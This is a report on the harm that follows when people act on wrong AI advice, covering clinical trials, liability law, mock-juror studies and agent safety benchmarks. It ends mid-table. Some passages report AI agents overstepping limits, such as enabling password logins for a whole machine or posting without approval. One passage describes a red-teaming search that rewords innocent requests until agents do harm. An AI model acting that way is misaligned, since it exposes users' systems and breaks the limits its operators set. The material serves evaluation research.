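An explanation might help people reject wrong advice by exposing the faulty reasoning behind it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients' breathing failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

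Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured map over the X-ray that marked the areas the model had used. For the model biased by age, the map highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs, which should have been a strong clue that something was wrong.

Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that it was still 9.1 points below the unaided level with explanations. That improvement of about 2 points was not statistically significant. Explanatory maps like these also add little when the advice is right. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised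 accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding maps raised it only to 88.5.

A written explanation may be easier to check than a coloured map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from text and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

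| Form of advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges separate cases where the model's explanation was correct from those where it was not. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

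Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed wrong advice less often when the model reasoned step by step than when it gave the list, but about as often as when it gave the diagnosis alone. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify the model's errors, but only the comparison with the list supports this. The advantage over the diagnosis alone seems to arise because the model gave more right answers when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists accepted more of them. An analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format.

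The figures for wrong advice also rest on few cases. Of the 20 cases, the model got four wrong when it gave step-by-step reasoning and five when it gave the diagnosis alone. Radiologists may have followed the list at a high rate partly because of its length. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other possibilities.

Some of this agreement could be coincidence, because a case that misleads a model may mislead a doctor in the same way. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) checked for this by generating AI suggestions even in consultations where the doctor could not see them. Doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 55.8 per cent of cases when they saw it and in 38.8 per cent when they did not. With only 13 doctors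 in the study, the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). If the estimates are right, about 70 per cent of these matches would have happened without the advice.

### Fluent explanations for lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of AI explanation among 623 lay people. They judged whether each of 12 skin images showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI advising them was always wrong on two of the images. Some saw only its prediction and confidence score, while others also read an explanation by a language model.

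The written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with the explanation and 8.6 without it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. The language model had to justify whatever the AI predicted, so for one harmless mole it described irregularities that fitted melanoma. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said that fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

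The explanation still helped overall because the AI was usually right, with a net gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. The explanation added 4.8 points when the prediction was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so it would stop helping once the AI was wrong in about 42 per cent of cases (4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)). This calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. If missing a melanoma is far worse, the explanation could do net harm at a much lower error rate.

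Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a more difficult task, in which they had to name the skin disease themselves. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with the prediction. This may not mean the physicians were much harder to mislead, because without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score as before.

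Better evidence that expertise helps is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. But the measure of deference is flawed, because Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong, which would include people who would have failed those cases alone.

Explanations sometimes expose errors. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how lay people understand radiology reports, found tasks where both the people and the AI were wrong at first. Seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction shifted people towards the right answer.

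None of these experiments isolated the effect of stated confidence. Every group in Xu and colleagues' study saw the AI's confidence score, and the researchers note that their instructions to the language model may have given its explanations a confident tone. Some of the effect they attribute to explanations could therefore come from the tone. Lay participants' own confidence was not a reliable safeguard either, because it matched their accuracy less well when they read explanations of wrong predictions.

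### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice might stop it from shaping how they view the case. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to judge each image before or after seeing the AI's prediction. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher when the prediction came first, though this difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share was 19 points higher.

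The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. This would be expected if people who commit to an answer first reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice, since the AI was right about 80 per cent of the time. However, the comparison is imperfect because participants who saw the AI's prediction first reconsidered each case with it hidden, while the others made their final decision with it on the screen.

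Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software that points to the same drawback. Suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Asking users to commit to an answer before they see the advice may therefore suit a system that is often wrong on cases the user understands well, but it could do more harm than good with a very accurate system.

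### Training, warnings, delays and required reasons

Jabbour, Spitzer, Xu and their colleagues ran trials that randomised explanations or the order of judgement and advice. The evidence for other remedies is weaker. Qazi and colleagues trained every participant, and Lyell and colleagues warned every participant, so neither study tested whether these measures help. Spitzer and colleagues made radiologists in every group spend at least ten seconds on each case, so their study did not test the effect of a delay.

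Some hospitals require clinicians to give a reason for overriding serious alerts. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue that have proved feasible in single-site studies. But a hospital can introduce the requirement without improving decisions. Wright and colleagues found irrelevant reasons in override logs, which suggests that clinicians often treat the question as a formality. A written reason could also be used against a doctor later, so fear of liability might discourage justified overrides as well as careless ones.

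The same review lists software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and hides the kinds they usually override. This could reduce the number of alerts, but it relies on people rejecting the right ones. For the frequent overriders in Cho and colleagues' study, the software would hide many kidney alerts that reviewers thought the prescribers should have followed.

Of the factors below, only experience clearly makes people override more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice.

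| Factor | Overriding of wrong advice | Overriding of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Many alerts at once | Probably rises | Rises |
| Repeated alerts | Rises | Rises |
| Low specificity | Rises | Probably rises |
| Poor timing | Probably rises | Probably rises |
| Label of high severity | Unknown (overrides fall slightly overall) | Unknown (overrides fall slightly overall) |
| Heavy workload or interruptions | No effect found | No effect found |
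| Experience | Rises | Little change |
| Seniority in the emergency department | Unknown (overrides fall overall) | Unknown (overrides fall overall) |
| More severely ill patient | Unknown (overrides fall overall) | Unknown (overrides fall overall) |
| Specialty | Unknown (little difference overall) | Unknown (little difference overall) |
| Habit of overriding | Rises slightly | Rises more |
| Prior trust in AI | No effect found | Not tested |
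| User's own confidence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feedback on outcomes | Too weak to correct wrong labels | Not tested |
| Maps of what the model used | No significant change | Little change |
| Fluent explanation, lay people | Falls | Falls |
| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with diagnosis only | Little change | Probably falls |
| List of five, compared with diagnosis only | Falls | Little change or rises |
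| System's stated confidence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Probably rises | Probably rises |
| Training, warnings or forced delay | Unknown | Unknown |
| Required reason for overriding | Unknown | Unknown |

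## Who is held responsible when a person acts on wrong advice

Fear of liability may also affect whether people follow advice, since a doctor can be sued for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. Another reason for evaluators to understand liability is that arguments over fault can determine which harms anyone records.

### Cause, blame and payment

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who examines a patient with chest pain. Following the department's guideline, she consults a new AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76 per cent chance of condition A, 13 per cent of condition B and 11 per cent of several rarer conditions combined. The symptoms fit A, so she starts treating A. The patient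 has one of the rarer conditions, for which the treatment is dangerous.

The wrong advice and the doctor's decision both helped to cause the harm, but that doesn't settle whether she is to blame. Under the usual rules she was negligent if an emergency specialist would have decided correctly, but her department had told her to use and trust the system, and she had little time. In England, the patient could sue the hospital trust that employs her, which may have to pay for her negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong.

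The system may not have been at fault. If its probabilities are accurate, 24 of every 100 patients with this result do not have condition A. Advice to treat all 100 for A is wrong for those 24, even though the system is working as well as it can.

### The standard of care in the United States

A US patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the *standard of care* and caused the injury by doing so. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do. Courts have traditionally relied on expert witnesses to establish what doctors customarily do, but courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done.

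Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this law to AI advice in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They assume that the doctor chooses between a standard and a nonstandard treatment, and that only one is right for the patient.

| AI recommends | Is the advice right? | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Yes | No harm | Harm, doctor liable |
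| Standard treatment | No | Harm, doctor not liable | No harm |
| Nonstandard treatment | Yes | No harm | Harm, doctor not liable |
| Nonstandard treatment | No | Harm, doctor liable | No harm |

A doctor is liable only if a nonstandard treatment harms the patient, whatever the AI recommended. Price and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, conclude that the safest way for doctors to use AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions they would have made anyway. Doctors who did this would gain little from a system that could find better treatments than the standard one.

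Lawsuits are therefore a poor measure of indirect harm. Following wrong advice harms the patient in two of the eight scenarios, and the doctor is liable in only one of those two. In the other, the AI recommends the standard treatment to a patient who needed something else, and the patient probably has no case against the doctor.

The standard of care could change as more doctors use AI. Following its advice might become normal practice, which would protect doctors who followed a nonstandard recommendation that turned out to be wrong. Ignoring the advice might also become negligent, but probably later, because US courts often protect doctors who follow an older practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts.

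### Developers and the learned intermediary

Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, a US drug company that adequately warns doctors about a drug's risks does not have to warn each patient. Courts reason that the doctor knows the patient and can judge which warnings matter. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine may also protect the developer of software that advises clinicians. But they note that scholars doubt whether a doctor can serve as an intermediary if she cannot see the system's reasoning.

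The doctrine gives no such protection when a chatbot advises patients directly. Etkin and Joralemon cite a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart medicine, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5 per cent had used ChatGPT for health information. Almost a third of those users, or about 7 per cent of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of its answers. Nobody checked how many of the changes were harmful.

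In May 2025, a federal court held that a chatbot could count as a product in a lawsuit over defective design, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the decision. Etkin and Joralemon expect liability to spread to doctors, who might be considered negligent if they never ask patients about chatbot advice, and could then be liable for harm from advice they never saw.

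Few injuries from software have led to published court decisions. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three groups: faulty software for managing care, software that clinicians consulted about a patient, and software built into devices.

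The harm could pass through a person even when the software gave no explicit advice. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, patients' lawyers argued that a confusing screen had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which is closer to the cases considered here, a heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", the physicians followed this result, and the patient died weeks later.

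The court allowed a trial on the claim that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right conclusion themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence agreement gave physicians the final decision. A developer can therefore reduce its liability by changing a contract, without making its advice safer.

Mello and Guha also found that patients struggle to win cases unless they can identify the specific defect in the software, which is especially hard with AI. They advise hospitals to assess each tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm the uncaught errors could do, and how likely the injured are to win compensation. The first three correspond closely to the steps from wrong advice to damage. The fourth affects a hospital's costs, but an evaluator who included it would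 report less harm from a tool because its victims found it hard to sue.

### Whether the clinician can check the advice

US regulation of decision support software also depends heavily on the clinician's ability to judge its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiograms. It must work with medical information, support recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA calls software that meets these criteria "non-device" decision support and regulates the rest as medical devices.

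This makes sense if a clinician who can examine the reasons for a recommendation will usually notice when it is wrong. If the clinician cannot examine the reasons, a regulator has to make sure the software itself is safe. But developers found the test hard to meet. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), guidance from 2022 seemed to require almost impossible amounts of disclosure, and developers did not know how to explain a recommendation without revealing trade secrets.

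The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will not enforce the device rules against certain software that offers a single recommendation. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency would count against the system in Holm and colleagues' example, because a doctor in a busy emergency department may have no time to read an explanation.

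However, Lyell and colleagues' experiment with medical students showed that people who can check advice do not always catch its errors. An evaluator should therefore record whether the person could have checked the advice and, separately, whether they did.

### Product liability and human oversight in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Holm and colleagues noted in 2021 that some countries did not treat software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

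A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

If a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim, so a developer could not escape liability merely because a doctor made the final decision. But a patient who carelessly followed a chatbot's advice might recover less or nothing, because the injured person's own fault can reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability.

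It is uncertain whether a single wrong answer would make an AI system defective, because the EU's product liability directive does not treat information itself as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that wrong advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so was injured. A developer might compare its system's answers to the column, but a claimant could reply that the software producing them is a product.

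The directive also excludes much of the harm that engineers could cause by following an agent's advice. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for damage to property used only for work or loss of data used professionally. If an engineer destroyed a company's database, the company would have to rely on its contract or other law.

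The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Organisations that deploy the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

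An agent that answers engineers' questions would usually not be high-risk under the Act. Even where the duties apply, complying with them may not prevent harm, since wrong recommendations still influenced the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

### New York's "intervening human actor" clause

New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, originally had a rule for harm that passes through another person. The first version, reproduced by Counsel Stack, dealt with "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably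 have prevented or reduced the harm.

Lawmakers later removed the clause. The governor agreed to sign the original bill if they then replaced much of its text with language from a California law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The replacement bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause in its definitions. It only leaves large developers free to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

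Neither version covers most of the harm considered here. The original applied to harm from weapons of mass destruction, or from criminal conduct by an AI model without meaningful human intervention. The replacement keeps similar categories and adds models that evade control. If an engineer ran a wrong command in good faith and caused $1 billion in damage, the engineer's decision would probably count as human intervention, so the law would not apply. The replacement also gives injured people no right to sue.

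Evaluators can still use the discarded clause because they can measure two of its conditions. If a developer's own tests found that 60 per cent of users carried out wrong commands, the developer could hardly call such conduct unforeseeable. If a different design reduced the figure to 20 per cent without making users reject more correct commands, much of the harm was preventable.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

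Price and colleagues worked out liability from legal rules, but in the United States a jury may decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors would make that judgement. The researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of the others were excluded because they had failed comprehension checks.

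Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The dose harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

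Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. Higher ratings mean the doctor seemed more reasonable.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
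|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The figure of 6.07 corrects an apparent misprint in the paper, which gives 60.07 on the seven-point scale.

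The patient was always harmed, so doctors who accepted the advice had followed wrong advice, and those who rejected it had overridden right advice. In 2020, participants judged doctors who followed wrong advice more leniently than those who overrode right advice, whichever dose the AI recommended. This contradicts Price and colleagues' scheme, in which a doctor who follows wrong advice to give nonstandard treatment is liable and one who rejects right advice to give it is not. In the later study, accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice received statistically equivalent ratings in all three groups.

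A doctor who rejected the standard dose also gave the patient five times as much of the drug, so comparing acceptance with rejection mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of the dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it (5.77 − 4.55), and the difference was also 1.22 for the nonstandard dose (5.09 − 3.87). By 2023, the difference among US adults was only 0.42 points for either dose. People may have become less impressed by AI, but differences in recruitment or question wording could also explain the change.

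### Radiologists who miss what AI found

Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 potential jurors to consider two lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed a problem, one over bleeding in a patient's brain and the other over an abnormality in a patient's chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, while others read that an AI system had found the problem or had also missed it. Some were also told how often the AI made errors.

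In the brain case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. Nearly 75 per cent did so when the AI had found the bleed, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient, and this fell to a third if participants knew how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

A follow-up published in March 2026 varied only how the radiologist worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of the duty of care if the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had read it both before and after.

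These participants read short descriptions and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict affects what the parties accept in a settlement.

### How verdicts could push clinicians to follow advice

Suppose a radiologist doubts an AI warning of a brain bleed. She can order another scan, which costs her 1 unit of trouble, or dismiss the warning. Losing a lawsuit would cost her 50 units, and to keep the example simple, every missed bleed leads to a verdict. If she considers only her own costs, she should order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above this threshold:

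threshold = cost of the scan ÷ (chance of losing the lawsuit × cost of losing)

If jurors ignored the AI's warning and found against her 56 per cent of the time, the threshold would be 1 ÷ (0.56 × 50), or 3.6 per cent. At 75 per cent, it falls to 2.7 per cent, so she would order scans for some patients whose warnings she would otherwise have dismissed. The threshold falls by about a quarter whatever the two costs are.

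The incentive reverses when the AI gives no warning. If jurors find against the radiologist only 50 per cent of the time when the AI also missed the bleed, the threshold rises to 4 per cent. If they do so one-third of the time, it rises to 6 per cent. Verdicts like these could make radiologists follow more false alarms and search less carefully when the AI finds nothing.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. This pressure to agree could still benefit patients overall if the AI's warnings are right much more often than radiologists' doubts about them. But jurors would be encouraging radiologists to agree with the AI whether or not a particular warning is right.

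Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result might protect radiologists in court without making patients safer. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments, judging the image first did not significantly change final accuracy. AJMC (2026) says nobody knows whether reading the scan twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

### Competing views of responsibility

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts think the clinician should answer for the final decision when an AI system only assists. This gives patients an identifiable person to hold to account, and it gives that person a reason to check the AI's advice. Radiologists are less united. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41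 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

Holm and colleagues reply that clinicians cannot be expected to catch most errors made by a system that performs better than they do. If a careful doctor would also have followed the advice, the patient cannot prove negligence. As systems improve, fewer patients may be harmed, but those who are may find it harder to get compensation.

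The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because taking the blame harms the person and protects the system's reputation. The junior doctor whom Holm and colleagues discuss fits this description well.

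But some people do have real control. An engineer with a test server and enough time could try a suspicious command safely, and excusing an engineer who skipped the test would remove a reason to run it. Even Holm and colleagues accept that a clinician could be negligent for following obviously flawed advice. Elish's argument is therefore strongest when the person had little time, knowledge or authority to refuse, and evaluators can investigate all three.

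The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does, because nobody can fully predict its behaviour and it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can neither predict nor control. He called this a "responsibility gap". The best reply is that developers can often predict a system's error rate, even if they cannot predict which answers will be wrong. A company that knows its agent gets 5 per cent of answers wrong can be responsible for releasing it without safeguards.

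That reply works less well for errors that no reasonable developer could have avoided. Holm and colleagues imagine two systems that each detect 97 per cent of cases of a dangerous cancer but miss different patients. A patient whose cancer one system missed could point out that the other would have found it, but this would not prove that the first system was defective, because the second misses just as many people.

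Holm and colleagues therefore favour *no-fault compensation*, which pays patients for unexpected harm from treatment without asking who was negligent. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Patients there cannot sue for damages, and a public body decides whether the injury was an ordinary consequence of the treatment. From 1992 until a reform in 2005, patients had to show that there had been a medical error.

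No-fault schemes can cost more because more people qualify, as happened in New Zealand. Critics also argue that these schemes weaken the incentive to avoid mistakes. Holm and colleagues suggest that a fund could pay the patient first and then recover the money from a developer whose design caused the harm. Someone would still have to investigate the cause, but the patient would not have to wait for the result. Without such an investigation, the scheme's records would not show which patients were injured by wrong advice, so they could not be used to measure indirect harm.

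### Counting harm separately from blame

An evaluation should count indirect harm regardless of who is liable for it. Suppose wrong advice from an AI system injures 40 patients in a year, and courts would hold doctors liable for 25 of the injuries, the developer for 5 and nobody for 10. A developer that counted only the injuries it was liable for would report 5. If a new licence made doctors responsible for every decision, the developer might report none the following year, even if another 40 patients were injured.

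Information about fault still helps people decide what to fix. For each harm, evaluators should separately record any fault in the advice, the person's chance to check it, and the choices made by the organisation that deployed the system. Here is how they might record the junior doctor's case and an invented case of an engineer who followed an agent's advice.

| | Junior doctor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
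| Harm | Patient injured by a dangerous treatment | Ten-hour outage |
| Fault in the advice | Uncertain, because the system gave the true condition a low probability that may have been accurate | Clear, because the agent relied on an outdated manual |
| Chance to check | Poor, because she had little time and less expertise than the system seemed to have | Good, because a test server was available and there was no deadline |
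| Deployer's choices | Told staff to use the system and trust it | Left the outdated manual among the agent's sources |

Evaluators should not turn these entries into percentages of blame that add up to 100. A current manual would have prevented the whole outage, and so would a trial run on the test server. Dividing the ten hours between these two failures would therefore understate how much the company could gain by fixing either one.

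Before reviewers learn how much damage followed, they should rate how much opportunity the person had to check the advice. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to overestimate how easy the mistake was to see. For example, a reviewer who knows that a patient died might judge the junior doctor more harshly than a reviewer who sees only the information the doctor had on her screen.

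## What agent evaluations count now

An evaluation can keep records like these only if it observes what the person did, so it helps to sort current tests by whose actions they score. Suppose a command would expose a company's server to attackers. An agent might run the command itself, or recommend it to an engineer, who might run it or refuse.

| What the test scores | Agent runs the command | Engineer runs it on the agent's advice | Engineer refuses |
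|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| The agent's advice | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| The engineer's actions | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| *What happened to the server* | *Exposed* | *Exposed* | *Safe* |

Only a test that scored both the agent's actions and the engineer's would give the right result in all three columns. Some tests let users act, but the evaluations below mostly score only the agent's actions.

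### Tests of the agent's actions

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In one case, a user asks for a restricted account on a machine that people log in to remotely. The agent should change only that account's settings, but it turns on password logins for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack.

To find such cases, the researchers started with 66 ordinary tasks. A language model proposed harms that might plausibly occur, along with small wording changes that made each harm more likely but kept the request innocent. Three other models scored the severity of each proposed harm from 0 to 100 and judged how feasible and plausible it was. This left 361 reworded requests. The agent then carried out each request, and if it did no harm, the system reworded the request and tried again, up to ten times. A model that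 read a summary of each run graded the harm the agent actually did on six levels, from none to critical.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, did some harm in 72.5 per cent of searches involving the operating system and 60.8 per cent of those involving several applications. The harm was high or critical in about one search in ten. The larger Claude 4.5 Opus did harm in 85 to 87 per cent of a sample of 120. For Haiku, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with the original wording, so the figures show how often a determined search finds a failure, not how often the models do harm in ordinary use.

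In this test, the user only writes the request. If the agent had told the user which setting to change, and the user had changed it, the machine would have been just as exposed. But the test has no user to follow the advice, so the settings would have stayed the same and the test would have recorded no harm.

The researchers also exclude ordinary mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, because they expect more capable models to make fewer of them. They count only harmful changes that the agent made deliberately, including those it made because it misunderstood the request. Wrong advice is often an ordinary mistake. The Amazon tool that relied on an outdated wiki wasn't trying to cause an outage, so this definition would probably exclude its error even if the test had included an engineer.

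### A harm category that includes guidance

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a set of models that classify an agent's work as safe or unsafe from its record. If the work was unsafe, they also label where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what kind of harm resulted. The physical harm category covers behaviour that endangers health "directly or indirectly", including harmful guidance. Another label covers inaccurate or misleading information. An agent can therefore fail this test by giving bad advice alone.

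The judge evaluates a record of steps, each pairing an action by the agent with the result from its tools or environment. It should label the whole record unsafe if any step is unsafe. This catches an agent that does something dangerous partway through and then ends with a harmless message.

Software wrote any user messages in the record. For each training example, the developers' system selected a risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, and set in advance whether the agent would avoid the danger. It then generated a user's request, the agent's replies and simulated tool responses. A later check required unsafe records to show the harm or a clear path to it, so a record can count as harmful when the damage is only implied.

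Suppose a record ends with the agent telling a patient to combine two medicines that interact dangerously. The judge should mark the record unsafe whether the patient would have taken both, asked a pharmacist or ignored the advice. That label correctly identifies the advice as dangerous, but it doesn't measure how often people follow such advice.

The labels also show the type of harm but not its size, so a bad investment tip that costs someone £50 gets the same label as one that costs £50,000. And each unsafe record gets only one main type of failure. The Meta agent both posted without approval and gave wrong advice, so a reviewer would have to choose one failure, and the other would not be counted.

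The first version's test set had 500 records, half of them unsafe. Four models labelled each record, and two human experts reviewed each of the 227 records where the models' safety labels differed. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) enlarged the set to 1,000 records and added separate sets for OpenClaw agents and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The judge still reads only the record, so the newer version doesn't capture what a person does either.

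### Medical benchmarks

Medical benchmarks score advice more thoroughly. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote the marking criteria, which cover five aspects of an answer. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower. The models also remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. HealthBench measures the general quality of an answer, so a low score could mean that the advice was dangerous or just incomplete.

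*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades harm explicitly. The researchers built their benchmark, NOHARM, from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The mid-2026 version has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case that change details that should not affect the advice. Across the cases, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

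A rating of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, and a rating of 3 or less means that the doctor should not. Ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain. The distance from the middle of the scale gives the severity of an error:

| Severity | AI recommends a harmful action | AI leaves out a needed action | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
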